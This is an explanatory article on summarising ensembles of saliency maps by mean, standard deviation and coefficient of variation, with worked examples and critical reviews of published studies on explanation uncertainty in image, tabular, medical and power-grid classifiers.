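# Mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation as summaries of an ensemble of saliency maps

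## What is an ensemble of saliency maps?

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to one output of the model for one input. A feature's score is called its attribution, and it is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it. An ensemble of saliency maps is a set of maps for the same input and output, computed with different networks, random samples or scoring methods.

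For each feature, researchers usually reduce the set to its mean, standard deviation, and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They commonly take a high mean with a low spread as a sign that the feature reliably drives the output. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, concluded that such features are generally more likely to have influenced the model. How far that holds depends a good deal on the source of the maps.

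For an image, the features are pixels. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, also detected a cow. In the map for "cow", the high scores are on the one black sheep, which the network had apparently misclassified as a cow.

In a table, the features are the columns. Each row of the California Housing dataset describes a district by eight numbers (longitude, latitude, median age of the houses, total rooms, total bedrooms, population, households and median income), and a model predicts a house price from them. A saliency map for one row is eight scores, one for each number, which fit in a bar chart.

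### How a method computes one map

The simplest method is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. It measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers and kept only the absolute value at each pixel, so their maps show how strongly each pixel affects the output, but not whether increasing the pixel's value raises or lowers the output.

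Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), alters that derivative as it passes back through the network. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. At each ReLU, guided backpropagation sets the backward signal to zero if either that signal or the unit's input on the forward pass was negative. The resulting pictures are cleaner, but as Springenberg and colleagues note, the result is no longer a true gradient.

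Gradients have a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (a black image, say) and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input x:

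IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network and i is the feature. In the example, with a baseline of 0, x gets an attribution of 1, as it should. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). The method is also linear, meaning the map for a weighted sum of networks equals the same weighted sum of their maps.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a late layer of an image network, where the image is represented as a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for some standard networks), but it separates classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers only the cat.

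*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, a method based on game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so practical versions such as Kernel SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

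*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which randomly switches off parts of the input, such as words or image patches, and records the model's output for each variant. It then fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

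Given one network and one input, the four gradient-based methods return the same map every time. LIME and sampled SHAP do not.

### Where the members come from

Each map in the ensemble is called a member, and E(t,i) is the attribution of feature i in member t, where t runs from 1 to T. For the housing row, an ensemble with T = 5 is a grid with five rows, one per member, and eight columns, one per feature. The mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation each summarize the five values in a column.

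The members of an ensemble usually represent a larger distribution of maps. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the explanation distribution as the distribution of maps produced by fixing the input, drawing a network from some probability distribution over networks, and computing its map. If the explanation method is random, each draw also includes the method's random state. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) had earlier described the same distribution for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. The definition leaves the distribution over networks open, so an input has no single explanation distribution until someone chooses what may vary.

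| How the members arise | What varies | What stays fixed | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starting weights, order of the training examples, sometimes the data | Architecture, input, explanation method | Dependence on the accidents of training |
| Weight sampling | Weights or active units | Training run, input, explanation method | Sensitivity to disturbing one network |
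| Input noise | Small changes to the input | Network, explanation method | How quickly the map changes near the input |
| Randomised explanation method | The method's random sample | Network, input | Sampling error of the method |
| Several explanation methods | The definition of an attribution | Network, input | Disagreement between definitions |

The standard form of retraining is the deep ensemble, a set of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Chen and colleagues trained five networks that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists both as causes of maps that change from seed to seed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared how many top-scoring features nearly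 equally good networks share. Networks generally shared more of these features when they differed in data order or dropout than when they differed in starting weights. The maps from an ensemble that reshuffles the data but reuses the starting weights will therefore tend to agree more than those from a full deep ensemble.

One can also vary the data. *RoSHAP* (2026) computes SHAP values over bootstrap runs, each on a random resample of the data, and leaves randomness in the model to future work. The spread across runs estimates how much the scores would change with another sample from the same population, not how much they would change with the same data and a new seed.

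Retraining takes a lot of compute, while weight sampling needs only one training run. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with random units switched off, so each run gives a different output and a different map. MC DropConnect is similar but zeroes individual weights instead of units. Flipout learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights during training and then samples weights from it. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network.

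In all of these methods, the width of the sampling distribution depends partly on settings the researcher chooses. Chen and colleagues used a dropout probability of 0.2. For the Laplace approximation, they had to multiply the estimated curvature by 1.75 × 10¹⁰ to make the confidence of the sampled networks match the confidence measured on validation data. Without that factor, the weights would have varied too widely, and presumably the maps would have too. A standard deviation from weight sampling is hard to interpret without knowing such settings.

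SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many copies of an image, each with a little random noise added. Each member of the ensemble therefore explains a slightly different input. Because the network stays the same, a wide spread is a sign that the gradient varies sharply between similar inputs, and it gives no information about what another training run would have produced.

A randomised explanation method can give a different map each time it is run on the same network and input. RISE, the method behind the sheep example, covers the image with random masks, runs the network on each masked copy, and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masks that left it visible, so new masks give a new map. Using more masks per map shrinks this spread, in principle to nothing, whereas more computation per map does not make retrained networks agree. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME,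 their own randomised method, fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook.

The two kinds of randomness often arrive together, for instance when someone runs LIME once on each of twenty sampled networks. Chen and colleagues split the total variance of an attribution into two parts:

total variance = variance between networks of their average attribution + average over networks of the variance within each network

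The first part comes from the model and the second from the explainer. One LIME run per network estimates only the sum of the two. Separating them requires repeated runs on each network, which their LIME experiment did not include.

The last kind of ensemble keeps the network and input fixed and varies the explanation method. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, applied seven methods to one image classifier. Such maps need rescaling before they are combined, because RISE scores lie between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad scores are mostly tiny numbers around zero, and another of the seven methods can return arbitrarily large positive values that would dominate the rest. Seven hand-picked methods are also hard to regard as draws from a distribution. Their standard deviation describes only those seven, and adding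 an eighth could change it considerably.

### Two senses of uncertainty

An ensemble of saliency maps concerns uncertainty about an explanation, meaning how much the attributions would differ under another draw. Related work explains why a prediction is uncertain, using maps that score each feature by its contribution to the model's uncertainty. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro warn against confusing the two.

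Networks in an ensemble can make the same prediction with different attributions, or different predictions with the same attributions. Suppose two columns of the housing table were always equal. One network might rely on the first column and another on the second, so their attributions would differ even though both predicted the same price. Conversely, networks that differ only by a constant added to the output predict different prices but have identical gradients.

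The two senses can also be combined, because an explanation of uncertainty has its own uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates explanations of uncertainty, and one of its tests recomputes such a map under different random seeds and measures how similar the results are.

### Insertion and deletion scores

A map is faithful if its scores match what the model in fact uses. Nobody has an answer key for that, so researchers test maps indirectly, most often with the insertion and deletion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed. The deletion score works like this:

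1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top few with a constant grey value.
3. Run the network on the damaged image and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Repeat until no original pixel remains, plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability drops early and the area is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A good map makes the probability rise quickly, which gives a large area. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual interpretation that a high insertion score together with a low deletion score means a faithful explanation. The scores depend only on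 the ranking of the pixels, so two maps with very different values but the same order score the same.

The choice of filler can affect the classifier's output in unexpected ways. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval patch restored onto a plain canvas as a balloon, so they insert pixels into a blurred image instead. They avoid blur for deletion because a good classifier can infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. Mahlau and Nolde use random colours instead. Sundararajan and colleagues had a more basic concern about altering pixels, which is that the output may drop simply because the network was not trained on images damaged in that way. They found no empirical test that could distinguish such artefacts from a bad model or a bad attribution method.

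The scores also depend on the network's confidence, regardless of the map's quality. In Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean guided-backpropagation map of a deep ensemble had an insertion score of 0.86 for frogs and 0.30 for dogs. They took frogs to have the best explanations and dogs the worst. But dogs did better on deletion, with a score of 0.41 compared with 0.65 for frogs. Greater confidence on frogs would be enough to produce this pattern, since confidence raises both curves. The scores are safer for comparing different maps of the same images on the same network.

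## How are the three summaries computed and read?

All three summaries start from the grid of attributions E(t,i). For feature i in an ensemble of T members, they are:

mean_i = (1/T) × Σ_t E(t,i)

SD_i = √[ (1/(T − 1)) × Σ_t (E(t,i) − mean_i)² ]

CV_i = SD_i / mean_i

The mean is a feature's average attribution across the ensemble. The standard deviation (SD) is roughly how far a typical member is from that mean, and the coefficient of variation (CV) is the SD divided by the mean. Computing all three for every feature gives a mean map, an SD map and a CV map, each the same size as the original maps.

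The SD formula divides by T − 1 because the members are a sample from the explanation distribution. Their mean is computed from the same T values, so the values lie a little closer to it than to the true mean, and dividing by T would make the variance (the square of the SD) too small on average. Dividing by T lowers the SD by about 11% with five members and 2.5% with twenty. Every feature's SD shrinks by the same factor, so the choice doesn't affect which feature has the largest SD. It does matter when comparing SDs from ensembles of different sizes, or from papers that use different formulas.

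The mean and the SD have the same units as the attributions. If a model predicts house prices in dollars, the mean and SD of its SHAP values are also in dollars. The CV has no units, and multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged. This makes it attractive for comparing the spread of features, or of explanation methods, whose attributions differ greatly in size.

### An example with five networks and four features

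Suppose a deep ensemble of five networks gives these attributions to four features of one input:

| Feature | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Mean | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| B | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.79 |
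| D | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.70 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.83 | about 42 |

For feature A, the five values add up to 4.00, so the mean is 0.80. The differences from the mean are 0, 0.04, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.04. Their squares add up to 0.0040, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0010. The square root is 0.032, which is 4% of the mean.

A and B have the same mean, so they would have the same colour in a mean map. But A scored about 0.8 in all five networks, while B scored around 1.5 in two and almost zero in two others. On the usual reading, A reliably drives the output, whereas B matters on average but a retrained network might hardly rely on it.

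C and D also share a mean of 0.02. C's attribution is close to zero in every network, so C is usually considered safe to ignore. D's attributions vary widely. They indicate that D raised the output in three networks and lowered it in two, and the positive and negative values nearly cancel in the mean. A reader with only the mean map would dismiss both C and D, but D's SD of 0.83 shows that D may matter a great deal in any one network.

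The CV differs between A and B and is extreme for D. C has almost the same CV as B, although no network gave C more than 0.04, because C's CV is a tiny SD divided by a tiny mean. The usual reading of a low CV as a sign of reliability therefore makes most sense for features with sizeable means.

### From uncertain predictions to uncertain attributions

The practice grew out of medical imaging. In *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2018) trained networks to outline polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopy images. They ran each network ten times with dropout switched on and mapped the SD of the prediction at each pixel. They showed this map next to a guided-backpropagation map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction, but did not measure the uncertainty of the saliency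 map itself.

*Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen, 2020) introduced Monte Carlo guided backpropagation, which runs guided backpropagation several times with dropout and takes the standard deviation of the gradient at each pixel across the runs. The paper used ten runs and a dropout rate of 0.5. In its figures, green marks pixels that are important with high certainty, and red marks pixels that might be important but are uncertain.

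In one image, the network outlined the polyp correctly, but the ordinary saliency map highlighted both the polyp and a region at the far left. The new map showed the polyp as certain and the region on the left as uncertain. In another image, the network missed the polyp and outlined a large part of the colon instead. The ordinary map highlighted large regions there too, but the new map showed none of them as highly important, which would give a doctor reason to doubt the prediction. These are a few chosen images, so they illustrate how to read a spread but give little evidence that the reading is right.

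Other groups extended the approach in 2020. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues showed how to turn any explanation method for neural networks into one that gives a distribution of maps. They proposed percentiles so that users could choose how much confidence they require. *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty* combined Monte Carlo dropout with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score backwards through the layers to the input features.

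Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, replaced dropout with a deep ensemble. Their networks detected heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart and infections after surgery from repeated blood tests. The team gave each time step an attribution score, set negative scores to zero, rescaled each map to between 0 and 1, and computed the mean and the SD with the formulas above, including the T − 1. Their intuition, close to what is now the usual reading, was that a time step all the networks highlight is certainly relevant, and one that only some highlight is relevant with high uncertainty.

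Wickstrøm and colleagues also turned this reading into a rule, which keeps the mean attribution of a time step if its SD is below a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Their default threshold is the average SD over all the time steps of the input. For the four features above, without the rescaling, the threshold would be 0.41, so A and C would keep their means, and B and D would become zero. The filtered map would then show B, which has a mean of 0.80, as less important than C, which has a mean of 0.02.

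This default also always sets at least one time step to zero, even if the networks agree almost perfectly, because the SDs of an input cannot all be below their own average. The attributions it removes are uncertain relative to the rest of the same map, but not necessarily in absolute terms.

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes ways to check that the spread behaves sensibly. One is to randomise the weights of a trained network layer by layer, which gradually destroys what it has learned. The SD of the attributions should rise as this happens. It should also be higher for a network trained on randomly assigned labels than for one trained on the correct labels. The spreads from a method that failed these checks would have little to do with what the network learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the checks compare whole networks and do not test whether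 the right features within a map have the low spreads.

### Photographs, faces and house prices

By 2024, researchers had tried several individual pairings of an explanation method with a way of producing many networks. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro set out to compare such pairings systematically, and proposed the coefficient of variation (CV) to merge the explanation and its uncertainty into one map. They released the work in 2024 and published it in June 2025 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference.

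They produced their members in four ways: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, MC DropConnect and Flipout. For images, they combined each of these with guided backpropagation and with integrated gradients, making eight combinations. They left out LIME because it takes too much computation on images. The images came from CIFAR-10 and from FER+, a set of face photographs each labelled with one of eight expressions, such as surprise or contempt. The classifier was a small convolutional network with three blocks of layers followed by two dense layers.

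For tabular data, they used California Housing and a network with four dense layers. They combined the four sources of ensemble members with guided backpropagation and with LIME. As far as they knew, nobody had applied guided backpropagation to tabular data before. They drew each of the eight columns' mean attribution as a bar with the SD as an error bar, and plotted the CVs in separate charts.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro interpret a high value in the mean map as confidence that a feature influenced the decision, and a high value in the SD map as uncertainty about the feature's importance. They also take a higher CV to mean a less certain explanation.

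For a photograph of a truck, the mean map from guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant parts of the image more strongly than the mean map from integrated gradients, and its SD map was darker. For a surprised face, guided backpropagation picked out the facial features more clearly, and its SD and CV were low around them with all four sources of ensemble members. The mean maps from integrated gradients were scattered and noisy, which the authors suggest may come from adding up gradients over many steps. They conclude that guided backpropagation gives explanations with low uncertainty with all four sources.

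That conclusion is based on visual inspection of the maps. The regions described as relevant are those a person would expect to matter, but a network might be using the background. The SDs of the two methods are also hard to compare, because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the distance between the input and the baseline, and guided backpropagation does not. The attributions are therefore on different scales, so a smaller SD need not mean closer agreement. The CV is better suited to this comparison because the scale cancels out.

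The same difficulty affects the housing results. LIME generally gave smaller mean attributions than guided backpropagation, and the authors took this as a sign that the LIME maps agreed less. But feature C in the example has a small mean even though the maps agree closely on it. The CVs are more relevant evidence, and they were slightly higher with LIME for several columns, especially with deep ensembles and MC DropConnect. The authors advise caution in using those attributions. A couple of columns also had raised CVs with guided backpropagation, but less so. Some of the extra spread with LIME could come from its random sampling.

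From these results, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro drew their general conclusion about features with a high mean, a low SD and therefore a low CV. They also computed insertion and deletion scores, which are the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions. For these scores, they ranked the pixels by the mean map and by the SD map, but not by the CV map.

In the 2024 version, they define the SD as the average squared difference from the mean, with no square root, which is the variance. The missing root is probably a slip, since they correctly write the corresponding formula for predictions as a variance and then use the SD to measure uncertainty. They divide by T, not T − 1, and do not state how many members they used.

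However, anyone who implemented the formula literally would get a different CV map. Dividing the variance by the mean gives 0.001 for A, 0.57 for B, 0.01 for C and 28 for D, so C would look far more certain than B even though their true CVs are similar. The ratio would also depend on the units. Multiplying all the attributions by ten would multiply the ratio by ten, so it would no longer be a fair way to compare explanation methods.

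### The coefficient of variation as a map of risk

A surgeon removing a brain tumour can hold a tiny microscope probe against the tissue, and a network can classify the tissue from the probe's images. In *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to show the surgeon which parts of the image led to the classification and which of those parts to trust. They ran the network ten times with dropout on, computed a saliency map each time, and displayed the mean map together with the coefficient of variation (CV) map.

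They preferred the CV to the SD because attributions vary in scale from one pixel to the next. Different pixels belong to different visual features, which contribute to the output by different amounts. A pixel with large attributions will often have a large SD as well, so they divided the SD by the mean to make the spreads comparable. They called the result a risk map, where "risk" means variation that nobody has calibrated against actual errors. They advise the surgeon to trust a highlighted area only if its CV is low, which is a strict form of the usual reading.

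The data consisted of 68 videos, each from a different patient: 38 of meningioma, 24 of glioblastoma and 6 of breast cancer metastases. The researchers used 2,500 frames of each tumour type for training and another 2,500 for testing, with no patient's frames in both sets. The 5,000 metastasis frames came from only six patients. The researchers trained two small networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, on the training frames, and a larger one, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

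Roddan and colleagues judged the mean maps by a score called ADCC, which combines three measurements:

- **Average drop** is the percentage by which the class score falls when the image is multiplied by its saliency map, so that only the highly scored pixels remain visible. Lower is better.
- **Coherency** is the correlation between the original map and a new map computed from the masked image. Higher is better.
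- **Complexity** is the total size of the attributions, which is large for a cluttered map. Lower is better.

With each measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is their harmonic mean, after turning average drop and complexity round so that higher is better:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

A single bad result lowers the harmonic mean sharply. A map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and an average drop of 0.1 scores 0.82. If the average drop were 0.7, the score would fall to 0.51. The formula in the paper omits the factor of 3 in the numerator, but the reported scores must include it, since otherwise none could exceed about 33 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

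The researchers tested five explanation methods. Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad-CAM++ are refinements of Grad-CAM. Score-CAM masks regions of the image and measures the change in the class score. Recipro-CAM works similarly but is faster, and applies its masks inside the network. Each table cell gives the ADCC of a single map with dropout off, then the ADCC of the mean of ten maps with dropout on.

| Method | ResNet-18, tumours | MobileNetV2, tumours | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
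|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 76.6 → 77.7 | 29.3 → 48.0 | 67.9 → 72.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 76.2 → 78.2 | 37.8 → 59.5 | 67.6 → 72.1 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 74.8 → 75.6 | 24.5 → 37.1 | 64.6 → 71.8 |
| Score-CAM | 80.5 → 80.5 | 43.9 → 43.9 | 74.3 → 74.3 |
| Recipro-CAM | 66.5 or 72.8 → 75.9 | 33.3 or 35.8 → 55.5 | 63.0 → 70.9 |

The main text and the supplement give different starting values for Recipro-CAM on the tumour images. The supplement's 72.8 for ResNet-18 fits better with the three component measurements, and with this value the gain is 3.1 points instead of 9.4.

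The mean map scored higher with four of the five methods on every network, by a lot on MobileNetV2 and only a little on ResNet-18. Score-CAM did not gain. Roddan and colleagues suggest that it is already less prone to overconfidence because it runs the network on many altered images. But on all three networks, its coherency, complexity and average drop are identical to the last printed digit before and after averaging. Averaging ten different maps would be unlikely to leave every score unchanged, so the ten Score-CAM maps were probably the same, perhaps because dropout was not active while the program computed them. In that case, the result is no evidence about whether averaging helps Score-CAM.

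On ResNet-18, ADCC was higher even though the average drop got worse with all four of the other methods, for instance from 10.1% to 11.9% with Grad-CAM. The pixels highlighted in the mean map therefore preserved less of the class score than those in a single ordinary map. Coherency was the only component that improved with all four. On MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, the average drop improved.

Averaging may not be the main cause of the large gains on MobileNetV2 either. With Grad-CAM, a single pass with dropout on raised the ADCC from 29.3 to 45.0. Ten passes raised it to 48.0 and a hundred to 48.4. About five-sixths of the gain from ten passes therefore came from switching dropout on, without any averaging. The authors believe that randomly dropping features suppresses noise in the map, which could explain why a single pass helps.

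All of these scores concern the mean map. For the CV map, Roddan and colleagues show example images in which areas of low CV match areas of high attribution, and they take this as a sign that their method is precise. The formula alone should produce some match, because a high mean makes the CV smaller.

### The missing comparison at equal means

Neither study tested whether a low spread adds useful information to a high mean. A test would need pairs of features like A and B, with the same mean and very different CVs. A researcher could remove each feature separately, record how much the output changes, and repeat this over many inputs. If features like A regularly had the larger or more consistent effect, the spread would help identify the features that matter.

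Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compared features that differed in both mean and spread, and Roddan and colleagues never removed pixels based on their CV. The conclusion that features with a high mean and a low CV are more likely to have influenced the output could therefore be true because of the high mean alone. Distrusting a highlighted area with a high CV is a reasonable precaution, but neither study shows how often a surgeon who did so would be right.

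### Recent practice

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applies the three summaries to networks already in service. Chen and colleagues divide by T − 1 when they compute the variance, and they add a small positive constant to the mean in the denominator of the CV so that the CV stays finite when the mean is close to zero. In the example, a constant of 0.1 would give C a CV of 0.13 and B a CV of 0.84, which is closer to how much the networks actually disagree. The result depends on the constant, so a CV map computed this way should come with the constant's value.

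They also interpret the CV more cautiously, as a description of disagreement between the networks and not a direct measure of a feature's relevance. Their data support this distinction. Their five networks recognise voltage disturbances in a power grid. The signals were artificial, so the location of each disturbance was known. For each signal, they selected as many of the highest-scoring time points as the disturbance contained and measured their overlap with the true location on a scale from 0 to 1.

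For interruptions, where the voltage is lost for a short time, the points with the highest mean had an overlap of 0.11, while those with the highest CV had an overlap of 0.33. Chen and colleagues explain that the networks disagreed most around the transitions at the edges of the interruption. On the usual reading, a user would have distrusted the points that located the event best. The CV also had a higher overlap than the mean for voltage sags (0.40 compared with 0.36), but these two types of disturbance were unusual. Averaged over the seven types that were hard to locate, the overlap was 0.30 for the mean and 0.14 for the CV.

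## What does the mean map show?

For explanation methods that are linear in the model, the mean map is exactly the saliency map of the averaged model, whose output is the average of the members' outputs. These methods include input gradients, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values.

### The map of the averaged model

Call the T networks F_1 to F_T and their average F̄:

F̄(x) = (1/T) × Σ_t F_t(x)

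The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the input gradient of F̄ is the average of the T input gradients. For integrated gradients, if all the networks share one baseline, the line from x′ to x and the multiplier x_i − x′_i are the same for each of them, and so:

IG_i(F̄) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (1/T) Σ_t ∂F_t(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα = (1/T) × Σ_t IG_i(F_t)

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) derives that averaging the networks and then explaining the result is the same as explaining each network and then averaging the maps.

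For SHAP, let v(S, F) be the expected output of F when only the features in the set S are known. Expectation is linear, so v(S, F̄) is the mean of the T values v(S, F_t). The SHAP value of feature i is a weighted sum of differences between v with feature i and v without it, so the SHAP value for F̄ is also the mean of the members' SHAP values. Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues proved this in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* and checked it on ensembles of 10 to 100 small neural networks, where the two results agreed to five decimal places.

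The result also covers weighted averages. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) applies it to bagged and boosted ensembles, where each ensemble's output is a weighted sum of its members' outputs. If an ensemble gives more weight to its more accurate members, its mean map needs the same weights.

Sampled SHAP values satisfy the equality only up to sampling error. RISE satisfies it if every network sees the same masks. Guided backpropagation isn't a true gradient, but it also satisfies the equality if the networks run side by side and only their final outputs are averaged. Each network then receives 1/T of the backward signal. Dividing by T doesn't change the signal's sign, so the method sets the same entries to zero as it would for each network alone.

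The mean map is the natural explanation for someone who predicts with the whole ensemble, and its insertion and deletion scores should be computed on the averaged model. For someone who deploys only one of the five networks, the mean map explains a different model from the one in use. With Monte Carlo dropout, the averaged model is the average of the T dropout runs. The network with dropout off is generally a slightly different function, so its saliency map may not match the mean map.

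### Steps that break the result

Suppose a feature has a gradient of 1 in one network and −1 in another. The model that averages their outputs has a gradient of 0. If a researcher takes absolute values before averaging the maps, as Simonyan and colleagues did for single maps, the mean is 1. If they first set negative values to zero, as in Grad-CAM, the mean is 0.5. Averaging the signed gradients first and then taking absolute values or clipping gives 0, which matches the averaged model.

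Rescaling each map before averaging changes how much each network contributes to the mean. Suppose two features have attributions of 2 and 1 in one network, and 0.1 and 0.2 in another. Their plain means are 1.05 and 0.60. Dividing each map by its largest value first gives both features a mean of 0.75. The result is still the map of a weighted sum of the networks, but the weights in that sum change from one input to the next, so the rescaled mean doesn't describe any fixed model.

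The last problem is that deep ensembles usually average their members' probabilities, whereas saliency maps often explain the logits. Logits are the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

Averaging logit gradients and averaging probability gradients could produce mean maps that highlight quite different features. For example, an ensemble for a two-class problem might contain an undecided network, which gives a probability of 0.5, and a confident one, which gives 0.9975. If a feature has a logit gradient of 1 in the undecided network and 3 in the confident one, the mean is 2, and most of it comes from the confident network. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the logit gradient, which is 0.25 for the undecided network and about 0.007 for the confident one. The mean of these, which is the gradient of the average probability, is about 0.13, and nearly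 all of it comes from the undecided network.

### How much do maps vary between retrained networks?

The main measurement is by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They were interested in using classifiers for research, for instance to learn which visual features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. For that purpose, anything in a map that depends on chance in training is noise.

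They trained 30 networks for each estimate, with different random starting weights and a different order of training images. The main dataset was Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, at 128 by 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one over another. For each image, the researchers computed the mean map and the SD map, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

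signal-to-noise ratio = √(Σ_i mean_i²) / √(Σ_i SD_i²)

A ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks are larger than what they have in common. The ratio describes the whole map and can hide large differences between features. In the four-feature example, the ratio is about 1.0, although feature A's mean is 25 times its SD.

The table gives the average ratio over validation images. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit with its activity on a baseline input. The SmoothGrad row is for integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. "Top" and "intermediate" are the layers at which Grad-CAM was applied.

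| Method | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.742 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.789 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.365 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.628 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.772 |
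| Grad-CAM, intermediate | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 1.112 |
| Grad-CAM, top | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 1.593 |

Only Grad-CAM had signal-to-noise ratios above 1. For input gradients on ResNet18, the noise was 70% larger than the signal. A ratio of R corresponds to a typical similarity of R²/(1 + R²) between two networks' maps, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This similarity is about 0.26 for input gradients, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for top-layer Grad-CAM. SHAP maps of the same photograph would therefore have little in common before and after retraining a ResNet18.

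SHAP's low ratio doesn't make it a bad explanation method. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method very specific to what one network uses may show the influence of the starting weights more clearly. Grad-CAM's advantage is probably a little overstated, because the standard version has no negative values to cancel positive ones in the mean. If the values before clipping were pure noise around zero, setting the negative ones to zero would still give a ratio of about 0.68. The ResNet ratios for the top layer are far above that, but the ratio for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.816.

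The researchers also looked for single maps that differed strikingly from the mean. For a photograph of a golf ball, one network's gradient highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the area in the mean map. Because the researchers chose such examples by hand, the examples show that these differences can occur but not how often.

### Depth, width and starting weights

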